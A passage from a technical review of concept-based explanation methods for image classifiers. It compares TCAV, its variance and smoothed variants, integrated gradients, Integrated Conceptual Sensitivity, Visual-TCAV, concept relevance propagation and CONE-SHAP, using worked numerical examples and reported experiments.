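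To test the shortcut, they measured the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They tested 28 concepts across four networks and five datasets, including faces, skin lesions and online comments. Agreement with the penultimate layer was mostly above 0.75, with large exceptions. For stripes in the animal classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ResNet50's agreement was 1.00 one layer back, then fell to 0.66, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.24 in successively earlier layers. With an SVM, which the researchers recommend for such complex data, it fell from 0.95 to 0.44. On the face data, the method cut computing time by 13% to 32%.

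The perfect agreement one layer back arises largely because the remaining calculation is still linear. In ResNet50 and Inception-v3, another image classifier, the penultimate layer averages each feature over all positions in the image. Averaging is linear, so if the network is cut just before this layer, the TCAV score can again only be 0 or 1. If both CAVs are differences of average activations from the same pictures, the sign must also be the same. Agreement at earlier layers is better evidence for the shortcut.

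The shortcut also hides variation between images. If the sensitivity at an earlier layer is positive for half of the images in a class, the shortcut still gives a score of 0 or 1. That score can indicate which sign dominates near the end of the network, but not how evenly the images are divided between positive and negative.

Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on a network that classifies hair as blond or not. At the last Inception-v3 layer before the averaging, SVM-based CAVs gave the non-blond class an average TCAV score of 0.533 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Since each run can only produce 0 or 1, 16 runs must have scored 1 and 14 scored 0. All the images had the same sign in each run, and the sign changed between runs, so the average near 0.5 doesn't mean that the class's images were evenly divided, as it usually would. SignalCAV gave a score of 1 every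 time.

### Why the score changes from run to run

Each run uses new random pictures, which give a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They keep the concept pictures fixed and prove, under mild conditions, that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The sensitivity on a given image is a fixed gradient times the CAV, so its variance shrinks at the same rate.

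The sign of the sensitivity can be slower to settle. Let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that an image would have with a perfectly estimated CAV, and suppose that the estimates are normally distributed around it with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt N$. The probability of getting the wrong sign is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt N\,|\mu|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this probability is 46% with 100 random pictures, 16% with 10,000 and 2% with 40,000. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the estimate is positive half the time however many pictures the analyst adds. Wenkmann and Garreau call images with a sensitivity at or near zero "borderline points".

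Errors in the sensitivities do not average out across images, because all the images share one CAV. In the class where 90 images have a sensitivity of +0.01 and 10 have −5, an error that lowers every sensitivity by 0.011 makes all 100 negative. The TCAV score drops from 0.9 to 0, while the mean sensitivity moves only from −0.491 to −0.502.

Wenkmann and Garreau trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, and repeated the procedure ten times. They did this for networks that handle images, text, tables, and images combined with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as $1/N$ throughout, but the variance of the TCAV scores levelled off in many settings.

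The remaining variation depended on the network and the CAV training method. For one layer of ResNet50, with CAVs from logistic regression, the fitted curve levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.04. For a network that predicts income from census data, with SVM-type CAVs, it levelled off at about 0.27 for the concept "female". For one layer of a text classifier, with difference-of-means CAVs, it approached zero. None of the curves extends beyond 300 random examples, so they can't show whether the remaining variation would disappear with many more.

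Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference-of-means method with as many random images as possible to get a stable CAV. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images among several CAVs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues' original software does. In Wenkmann and Garreau's test with 2,000 random images, the variance of the average fell as the number of CAVs rose.

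### Replacing the count with a smooth curve

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with the advice to divide the images. They train one CAV on all of them and replace the hard count with a smooth function. An image with sensitivity $s$ counts as $\Phi(\alpha s)$ instead of 1 or 0. This value is close to 1 when $s$ is large and positive, close to 0 when $s$ is large and negative, and 0.5 when $s$ is zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes the curve steeper, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the score becomes the ordinary count.

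A single $\alpha$ for the whole class would ignore the fact that the sensitivity is noisier on some images than on others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore estimate $\tau(x)$, the standard deviation that sampling of the CAV causes on image $x$, and define the class score as

$$\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{s_{C,k}(x)}{\tau(x)}\right).$$

With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the image's sensitivity along the average CAV over many samples is positive, if the errors are normal and all values are equally plausible beforehand. This average CAV need not represent the intended concept. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{m-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the average over $m$ separate CAVs, each trained on one $m$-th of the pictures.

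With the paper's formulas, we can compare the options on a single image. The table uses $m = 4$ and gives the mean and standard deviation over repeated samples of pictures. The true sensitivity is zero for the neutral concept and twice the standard deviation of the estimate from all the pictures for the positive concept.

| Method | Neutral concept | Positive concept |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign only | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
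| Four CAVs, signs averaged | 0.50 ± 0.25 | 0.84 ± 0.18 |
| One CAV, smooth, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt 3$ | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.84 ± 0.13 |
| One CAV, smooth, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.92 ± 0.13 |

Dividing the pictures halves the spread for the neutral concept, which supports Wenkmann and Garreau's recommendation for borderline cases. For the positive concept, it slightly increases the spread and pulls the average towards 0.5, because each of the four CAVs is noisier than one trained on all the pictures. The smooth score in the third row has the same averages with less spread. For a neutral concept, its variance is about a third lower than that of the averaged signs. Schnoor and colleagues prove that it is never higher under assumptions that include normally distributed CAV errors with a known covariance. Analysts have to estimate the covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

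The researchers tested the scores on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and three trainings of the classifier. They redrew the example pictures 250 times at each of three sample sizes, from 40 to 400, and compared the smooth scores with an average over five CAVs. The version that matches this average had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, and the main benefit was a better indication of how certain each score is.

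Smoothing does not restore the information about size that the count discards. In the earlier example, the class has 90 images at +0.01 and 10 at −5. If the sampling noise $\tau$ is 0.1 on every image and $\kappa = 1$, the 90 images count as 0.54 each and the other ten as practically 0, so the class score is 0.49 instead of 0.9. If more pictures reduce the noise to 0.001, the score returns to 0.9. Neither score reflects that the negative effects are 500 times as large as the positive ones, because no image can count as less than 0.

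A CAV can also be stable and still point in the wrong direction. In the bird experiments, Schnoor and colleagues computed two reference CAVs for an attribute. The first compared all pictures with the attribute to all pictures without it. The second made this comparison within each species and averaged the differences. The share of images with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so the first CAV may partly represent the species instead of the attribute.

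## Sensitivity and contribution: experiments in which the two levels part

Even with a perfect CAV, a concept's sensitivity (the effect of adding slightly more of it) and its contribution (the effect of what is already there) can have opposite signs on the same image. In the earlier example, the zebra logit is $4u - u^2$, where $u$ is the amount of stripes. Each contribution in the table is the change in logit from an image without stripes, whose logit is 0.

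| Amount of stripes | Sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | −2 | +3 |

When the image has no stripes, the slope is steepest but stripes contribute nothing to the logit. At two units of stripes, their contribution is at its maximum and the slope is zero. At three units, the whole logit comes from stripes, but adding more would lower it. If every photograph in a class had three units of stripes, the TCAV score would be 0.

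A zero slope after a large rise, which researchers call saturation, is common in neural networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's output for the correct class as a black picture gradually turns into a photograph. The output rises early and then barely changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a minimal example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 even though $x$ produced the entire output.

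### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up the gradients on the way to the input instead of reading off the one at the end. The analyst chooses a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the input $x$. For an output $F$, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

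The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor before it is the change in the feature's value. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changes by 2, which makes the attribution 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise in the output. In practice, implementations approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

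The attributions of all features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets us read each attribution as a share of the change in the output.

There is more than one way to divide the change, however. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. A Shapley calculation, which averages over the orders in which the numbers could change, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature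 Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, even if they make up the object, because they don't differ from the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline is a blood sugar of zero, a patient whose level is zero gets zero attribution for it, although such a level would be fatal. Blurred images, random noise and averages over several baselines avoid some of these problems, but each defines the absence of a feature differently.

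### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply the same idea to concepts. They note that a high sensitivity may correspond to a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Their replacement, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), follows a line between the baseline's activations $a'$ and the image's activations $a$:

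$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k}(a,a') = \big((a-a')\cdot v_C\big)\int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\,d\alpha .$$

The first factor measures how much further the image lies in the direction of the concept than the baseline. The second is the average sensitivity along the line. $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, so the scores are changes in probability rather than in the logit. The class-wise score is the mean of these scores over images.

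ICS does not satisfy completeness, so we can't treat its scores as shares of a prediction, even when all of them are positive. Suppose an output is the sum of two activations, which are (1, 1) for the image and (0, 0) for the baseline, so the output rises by 2. A concept pointing along (1, 0) gets a score of 1, and a concept pointing along (0.6, 0.8) gets 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The scores add up to 2.96, more than the actual rise of 2, because the two directions overlap and ICS counts the overlap twice.

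With some baselines, the integral reduces to a simple formula. The concept-forgetting baseline moves the image's own activations backwards along the CAV, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$. The whole line then lies in the direction of the concept, so the concept gets credit for the whole change:

$$\mathrm{ICS}_{C,k} = p_k(a) - p_k(a - \lambda v_C).$$

The analyst has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, every concept seems unimportant, and if it is too large, every direction seems relevant. A fixed $\lambda$ also removes as much "stripes" from a photograph without stripes as from one full of them. If the network is cut at the penultimate layer, subtracting $\lambda v_C$ lowers the logit by $\lambda\, w_k \cdot v_C$ on every image, which is the sensitivity multiplied by a constant. The concept-occluding baseline is closer to a true contribution because it sets $\lambda$ separately for each image,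 moving the activations to the boundary of the classifier that defines the CAV.

Neither baseline is equivalent to erasing the stripes from a photograph. Schrouff and colleagues moved activations twice as far, which flipped the output of the concept's classifier, and still found an input that produced those activations and looked identical to the original.

A third baseline suits models with only two classes. At the last layer, the analyst moves the activations to the nearest point at which the model is undecided, with a probability of 0.5. If $\theta$ is the angle between the CAV and the model's weight vector, the score becomes

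$$\mathrm{ICS}_C = \cos^2\theta\,\,\big(p(a) - 0.5\big).$$

The concept affects only the first factor, and the image affects only the second. All concepts therefore have the same sign on any one image, and their order by size is the same on every image. With this baseline at this layer, if stripes outrank grass for the class, they also outrank grass on every image, whatever the photographs contain. The agreement between the levels follows from the formula, as it did for TCAV at the penultimate layer.

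### Coloured bars

Schrouff and colleagues tested the scores against a known answer, using noisy pictures of a single bar that was red or green and horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to recognise the bar's orientation, which was independent of its colour, and the network classified every test picture correctly. Changing a bar's colour altered the output by only 0.0011 on average, so the network practically ignored colour.

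The network's activations still contained information about colour, however, and the CAVs for red against green separated the two colours perfectly in all three layers. TCAV marked colour as significant in two of those layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts how many sensitivities are positive, regardless of their size.

Here ICS correctly gave colour a score close to 0 on individual pictures, and gave the concept "vertical" about +50 percentage points on vertical bars and −50 on horizontal ones. These scores are consistent with a prediction that starts undecided and ends up certain.

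An image that looks empty to a person can still get a confident prediction from the network. The researchers computed the network's probability of "vertical" for several baselines. It was 62% for a black image and 100% for a white one. Random noise images averaged 60%, but individually they mostly got confident predictions one way or the other. Relative to the white image, a vertical bar cannot raise the probability, while a horizontal bar lowers it by nearly 100 points. The range of the scores therefore varied with the baseline, although the gap between the relevant and the irrelevant concept was fairly consistent.

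### Objects pasted onto scenes

The second test used more realistic pictures, made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The pictures combined ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene so that the object did not predict the scene. Schrouff and colleagues trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The concept "dog" should matter to the first network but not to the second.

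A contrast score measures how well an attribution method separates the two cases. If $S_{C,k}$ is the class-wise score of concept $C$ for class $k$, the contrast is

$$S_{C,C}(\text{network that needs } C) - \max_k S_{C,k}(\text{network that does not}).$$

For TCAV, the researchers set the ideal value at 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For the mean ICS, higher is better.

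At the last layer of a ResNet50, with a concept-forgetting baseline, the median ICS contrast for six concepts was between 0.73 and 0.92 and varied little across resamplings of the images used to compute the CAVs. The 95% interval for the TCAV contrast, however, stretched from 0 to 1 for four of the six concepts. Irrelevant concepts tended to get a TCAV score of either 0 or 1 in a given run, rather than 0.5. The contrast formula subtracts the highest score among all the classes, so a single class at 1 is enough to bring the contrast down to 0.

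The advantage of ICS depended on the layer and the baseline. In a middle stage of the same network, the ICS contrast for the three objects was at most 0.09, with intervals that included zero, while the TCAV contrast ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. At the last layer, a black-image baseline reduced the ICS contrast to between 0.15 and 0.21, and the undecided baseline reduced it to 0.06 or less, so the concept that defines the class can have a score of 0.05.

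A poorly estimated CAV can also produce a low score. The CAV appears twice in the ICS formula, so an error in its direction affects the score twice. If a CAV should align perfectly with the class weights but its cosine with them is only 0.3, the two-class formula gives 9% of the correct score. On the coloured bars, the contrast fell from 45% to 15% when the researchers cut the number of training pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept pictures improved the results at most layers. A bad CAV can give TCAV the wrong sign with apparent confidence, whereas it is more likely to make ICS miss a concept that matters.

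### Zebras near and far, and a basketball game

The correct attributions for ordinary photographs are not known, but results on them still illustrate what the two scores measure. Schrouff and colleagues computed ICS for 100 zebra pictures at the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, a standard image classifier. "Striped" and "horse" both scored high for the class. "Dotted" and "zigzagged" had TCAV scores of 0.18 and 0.0002, which suggests that they count against "zebra", but their ICS scores overlapped with those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. These two concepts may have had a consistently negative slope but hardly any effect on the predictions.

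The researchers then compared three photographs of a zebra taken at different distances. As the camera got closer, stripes contributed more and "horse" contributed less, until the photograph's score for stripes was higher than the class's. This is plausible because stripes are harder to see from a distance than the outline of a horse. The researchers describe the photographs as cherry-picked, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

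The concepts tested for the class "basketball" were the ball, the hoop, the floor, the jersey, perceived gender and perceived race. All four game-related concepts had a TCAV score of 1. Gender scored 0.85 and race 0.91, which would normally suggest that both influence the prediction. ICS ranked the ball highest, followed by the hoop, then the floor and jersey. Its scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

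These results don't show that the network is fair. Schrouff and colleagues found that it correctly classified a few hand-picked images of players from minority groups, but they warn that this doesn't rule out bias. They collected the example images for the CAVs through an image search and judged gender and skin tone from captions and appearance. The resulting classifiers were about 99% accurate for the game-related concepts and 94% for gender, but only 75% for race. Since a poor CAV lowers ICS, the near-zero score for race may partly reflect poor measurement. Comparing the network's error rates across groups would be a better test of fairness.

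Among the individual photographs, the jersey scored higher in one where it was clearly visible than in one where it was not, and so did the floor. The ball scored high in general. The network probably relies on it so heavily because many of the class's pictures show only a ball.

### Visual-TCAV

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) also combines CAVs with integrated gradients, but adds a map of where the concept appears. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels. Each channel is a grid of activations showing how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image.

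The method first computes a difference-of-means CAV and averages it over positions. This gives one number per channel for how closely the channel is associated with the concept. A weighted sum of the channels then produces a concept map $M$, with values from 0 (concept absent) to 1 (concept as strong as in the example pictures).

Next, it computes integrated gradients of the class logit for every channel and position, starting from activations of zero. It discards the negative values and rescales the rest. For the class whose logit rose most from the baseline, they sum to 1, and for other classes to proportionately less. If $I_{qi}$ is the rescaled value at position $q$ in channel $i$, and $\hat v_i$ is the channel's association with the concept (scaled to at most 1, with negative values set to zero), the concept's attribution is

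$$c_{C,k}(x) = \sum_q M_q \sum_i \hat v_i\, I_{qi}.$$

In a simple example, an image has two positions and two channels. The concept map is 1 at the first position and 0.5 at the second, and the channels' associations with the concept are 1 and 0.2. The gradients at the first position are 0.5 and 0.1, so that position adds $0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52$. The gradients at the second are 0.1 and 0.3, so it adds $0.5 \times (0.1 + 0.06) = 0.08$. The concept's attribution is the sum, 0.60.

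As with ICS, the same evidence can count toward several overlapping concepts, and De Santis and colleagues warn against adding the concepts' scores. Unlike ICS, this attribution cannot be negative, so a concept that counts against a class gets the same low score as one that has no effect.

In one photograph, the network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. "Spotted" also scored high for the dalmatian class as a whole, so the two levels agree. The class-wise score already suggested that the network might rely too heavily on spots, and the image-level score identified an error in which it probably did. To show that the spots caused the error, we would also need their effect on the ox logit. Subtracting the concept's ox attribution from its dalmatian attribution would not be enough, because the method discards negative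 effects.

The choice of baseline mattered less here than for ICS. De Santis and colleagues replaced the zero activations with average activations or random noise for five class-texture pairs, such as zebras and stripes. The ranking of images by attribution hardly changed, with rank correlations of about 0.97 or higher for each network. Rescaling probably explains some of this stability, since it removes differences in the total size of the attributions.

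### Letter tags on taxis, cucumbers and zebras

De Santis and colleagues tested their method on a variant of Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. They tagged photographs of taxis with a "T", cucumbers with a "C" and zebras with a "Z". Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size and position. They trained five networks, on training sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images tagged. Each network could learn to recognise the object, the tag or both.

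To find out whether the object or the tag mattered more, they tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged images per class: taxis with a "Z", cucumbers with a "T" and zebras with a "C". A network that relies on the object should still classify the images correctly, while one that relies on the tag should misclassify them.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which the networks mostly misclassified as taxis because of the "T". Accuracy on taxis fell little until every training image had a tag. As accuracy on cucumbers dropped, the cucumber's average attribution fell and the T tag's rose. The average attributions of the zebra and the C tag also moved in opposite directions.

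TCAV gave sensible results for the network trained without tags. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both the object and the tag, even when accuracy showed that their importance had changed considerably. These networks had learned to associate both with the class, and the sign of a sensitivity cannot indicate which association is stronger.

The "Z" tag was the exception, because the network trained entirely on tagged images called any picture without a "C" or a "T" a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag an attribution of almost zero. But it could not show that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags, because an absent tag has an empty concept map and so gets an attribution of zero. Pasting a "T" onto the picture and recording how far the zebra logit falls would reveal the role of the missing "T".

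As in the caption experiment, accuracy over many images cannot confirm the score of any single image. This also applies to a further test on larger networks, in which the researchers removed each concept's direction from the last layer's activations and gradually restored it. On one ResNet50 variant, the average gain in the class logit as a concept was restored was 4.23 for concepts ranked first by class-wise attribution, 0.49 for those ranked second and 0.02 for those ranked third. The class-wise ranking therefore predicted the concepts' effects well, but the researchers did not rank the concepts separately for each image.

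### Following relevance back through a concept

Another family of methods divides up the output without a baseline image. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the class score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. If input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total $z_j$ of unit $j$, it receives

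$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

A unit with a relevance of 6 and inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2, so the total relevance stays the same. The scores depend partly on how the network computes its output, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs can therefore get different scores.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) treat each channel as a concept. They let relevance pass only through the chosen channel and add up what arrives at the layer below. The sum is that concept's contribution to the prediction on one image.

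In one experiment, four channels that all responded to buttons or keys were active in both a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard". A general score for "buttons" or a list of the most active channels would hide these differences.

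Another channel responded to thin white strokes. It detected a watermark in photographs of safes and several other classes, including whistles and mops. In photographs of pumas and spider webs, it detected the whiskers and the web. Achtibat and colleagues therefore advise against deleting the channel to stop the network from using watermarks. In the safe photograph they studied closely, the watermark channels supported the prediction but were not decisive, so the network had also learned other features of safes.

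Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (*Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, 2024) use a CAV instead of a channel as the filter. They multiply the relevance at a layer by the concept's direction, $R_C = R \cdot v_C$, and pass the result back to the pixels. This lets them study concepts spread over many channels, but the relevance no longer adds up to the original total.

They then sorted photographs by how much of the relevance lay in the direction of "wheel". The share varied greatly, and pictures with similar shares tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation on similar vehicles. Motzkus and colleagues suspect that a single vector captures particular views of a wheel rather than wheels in general, though the network may instead rely on wheels more in some pictures than in others. If they are right, a low score on a photograph of a lorry may mean that the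 CAV does not capture the lorry's wheels, even if the network used them.

### Two changes at once

Comparisons between TCAV and the integrated scores change both the measure and the aggregation rule. TCAV counts the signs of sensitivities, while ICS and Visual-TCAV average estimates of contribution. The other two combinations are averaging sensitivities and counting the signs of contributions, and we can calculate both for the $4u - u^2$ example. Suppose a class consists of four photographs with 0, 1, 3 and 3 units of stripes.

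| Measure | Share of positive values | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Contribution | 0.75 | +2.25 |

The published comparisons correspond to moving from the top left to the bottom right. Moving down a column changes only the measure, and moving along a row changes only the aggregation rule. In this example, both changes affect the result.

For the coloured bars, the difference between the scores may come mostly from the aggregation rule. If an irrelevant concept has a sensitivity of +0.001 on every image and the output is linear, its contributions will also be tiny and positive wherever the image has more of the concept than the baseline. Taking the share of positive contributions would still give a score of 1, whereas averaging the sensitivities would give 0.001. Schrouff and colleagues observed that the sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation,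 which fits this explanation. Reporting the mean sensitivity and the share of positive ICS scores beside the other two scores would show how much each change contributes. Visual-TCAV makes further changes by discarding negative values and applying a map.

TCAV and mean ICS are also both class-wise scores, so their conflict over gender and race in the basketball class is between two summaries of the same photographs, not between a photograph and its class. The near and far zebras come closer to isolating the difference between instance-wise and class-wise scores, because the network, concept, measure and baseline stay the same while the score for stripes moves above or below that of the class. Those scores differ from the class score in size. Counting the photographs whose ICS has the opposite sign to the class mean would show how often the sign differs as well. Visual-TCAV cannot be used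 for this count because none of its scores are negative.

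## Concepts that appear in only part of a class

Many concepts appear in only some pictures of their class, unlike the stripes in the zebra photographs. A car photographed from the street shows its wheels and windows, while one photographed from the driver's seat shows its steering wheel. Li and colleagues criticised class-wise methods for giving "steering wheel" one score for all pictures of cars. To illustrate the problem, they turned the results of ACE, the clustering method, into heatmaps by colouring each segment of a picture according to the TCAV score of its concept. Two segments from the same cluster then get the same colour, even if they affect the predictions for their respective pictures differently.

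The complaint is a little unfair to TCAV, because its score describes a class and was never meant to explain single pictures. But an analyst who has only a class score may well use it to explain one. Li and colleagues therefore score the segments of each picture first, then use those segment scores to calculate scores for individual pictures and for the whole class.

### Sharing out a logit

They also object that earlier methods treat concepts as independent. In their example, a guitar's strings are important, but without the body the network can't distinguish a guitar from a violin. Suppose the guitar logit depends on the visible parts as follows.

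| Visible parts | Guitar logit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Strings only | 0 |
| Body only | 3 |
| Strings and body | 6 |

Removing the strings from the full picture lowers the logit by 3, and removing the body lowers it by 6. These effects add up to 9, more than the full logit of 6, because both effects include the 3 points that require both parts.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could be added. The strings add 0 if they come first and 3 if they come after the body, so they get 1.5. The body adds 3 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so it gets 4.5. The two values sum to 6.

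For a picture with $N$ segments, let $v(S)$ be the value of a set of segments $S$, which here is the logit when only those segments are visible. The Shapley value of segment $i$ is

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{j-1}}\sum_{\substack{S \ni i\\ |S| = j}} \big[v(S) - v(S\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

The term in brackets is the difference that segment $i$ makes to one set. The formula averages this difference over all sets of the same size that contain $i$, and then over all sizes. The segments' values add up to the total to be shared, segments that always make the same difference get the same value, and a segment that never makes a difference gets zero.

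Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) illustrate the need for such averaging in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* with a film review: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" is neither positive nor negative by itself, so it would score about zero alone, but it reverses the meaning of the words that follow.

Shapley values have drawbacks too. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) mentions an earlier critique that they are hard to interpret when features depend on one another. The guitar example requires the logit for a picture of strings without an instrument, and the network may never have been trained on such a picture. The calculation also takes too long for real pictures, because the number of sets doubles with each additional segment.

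### Neighbours instead of all segments

Li and colleagues' method, CONE-SHAP (concept-based neighbor Shapley), finds concepts by clustering segments, as ACE does. It uses 20 clusters per class.

The method then measures what the network loses when segments disappear. If $x \setminus S$ is the picture without the segments in $S$, the value of the set is

$$v(S) = f_k(x) - f_k(x \setminus S).$$

When all segments are included, this definition gives the same Shapley values as adding segments to an empty picture. In the guitar example, removing the strings lowers the score by 3 if they are removed first and by 0 if the body has already been removed, so the average is again 1.5.

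With 145 segments per picture (15, 50 and 80 at the three scales), there are more than $10^{43}$ possible sets of segments. CONE-SHAP therefore considers only sets of a segment's neighbours, which either touch it in the picture (physical neighbours) or belong to the same concept (semantic neighbours). Since a segment can have many neighbours, the method randomly samples five and calculates the Shapley value within that sample, which requires roughly $2^5 = 32$ versions of the picture per segment.

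Semantic neighbours matter when a picture contains several copies of the same thing. Suppose that seeing at least one wheel adds 2 to the jeep logit and further wheels add nothing. In a picture with four wheels, removing any one of them has no effect, so scoring them one at a time gives each wheel 0. When the calculation also removes the other wheels, only the last removal lowers the logit. Each wheel is last in a quarter of the possible orders, so each gets an average score of 0.5. This works only if the sample includes all four wheels. Under the formula above, a segment outside the sample stays in the picture, and one remaining wheel would reduce the other three scores to 0.

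As printed, a theorem by Li and colleagues limits the expected error from ignoring the other segments to $2\epsilon$ if the mutual information between a segment and any of its neighbours is at most $\epsilon$. (Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another.) This condition is probably a misprint. The method keeps the neighbours and ignores everything else, so the theorem should instead require that a segment depend little on the segments outside its neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the restriction to neighbours, prove a result of this kind, with a limit of $4\epsilon$ for a score based on log-probabilities instead of logits.

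The number of sampled neighbours was a compromise between accuracy and computation. In a test on five classes, Li and colleagues showed the network only the concepts the method ranked highest. Accuracy rose from 31.6% with one neighbour to 40.8% with four and 42.8% with five. They consider five sufficient, although accuracy was still rising. Repeating the sampling two or three times and averaging the results made little difference.

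### Three jeeps

CONE-SHAP scores a concept on one picture by adding up the values of all the concept's segments in that picture. Li and colleagues show the results for three pictures of jeeps. For the class as a whole, the body, windows, number plates and wheels are all important. The front window ranks highest in the first picture, with a score of 0.49, but it is out of view in the third, where the jeep's body ranks highest. The wheels matter in all three pictures, but to different degrees.

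This resolves the steering-wheel complaint, because a concept that is not in the picture has no segments and cannot receive credit. The three pictures illustrate the variation, but they don't show how often the most important concept in a picture differs from the most important one for its class, or whether jeeps are typical. Li and colleagues had the scores to count such cases but didn't report a count. Readers also can't compare the paper's main results at the two levels, because the instance-wise experiments were run on DenseNet-121 and the class-wise experiments on a different network, Inception-v3.

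### A sum for the picture and a mean for the class

CONE-SHAP can also produce a disagreement that has nothing to do with the network. Write $C$ for the set of all segments that belong to a concept, across all the pictures of the class. The two scores are

$$s_C(x) = \sum_{c \in C,\; c \text{ in } x} \phi(c), \qquad S_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\phi(c).$$

The score for a picture is a sum over segments, and the score for the class is a mean over segments. Suppose a picture of a jeep has four wheel segments with a value of 0.2 each and one window segment with a value of 0.5.

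| Concept | Sum over segments | Mean over segments |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Window | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The wheels rank first by the sum and the window by the mean. If every picture in the class had these same values, the wheels would be the most important concept in each picture, but the window would be the most important for the class. The disagreement would come entirely from using the sum for each picture and the mean for the class.

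The mean also depends on how finely the algorithm cuts the picture. If it splits the window into two halves worth 0.25 each, the window's sum is still 0.5 but its mean falls to 0.25. The sum better measures how much a concept contributes to one picture. A consistent class score would add up the segments within each picture and then average these sums over pictures. Li and colleagues describe their class score as an average over the pictures of a class, but their formula averages over segments.

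The formula also leaves out pictures that do not show the concept, because they have no segments to include. If only one of a hundred car pictures shows a steering wheel, the class score for "steering wheel" comes from that picture alone. A high score therefore does not indicate how common the concept is.

### Testing a ranking by removing concepts

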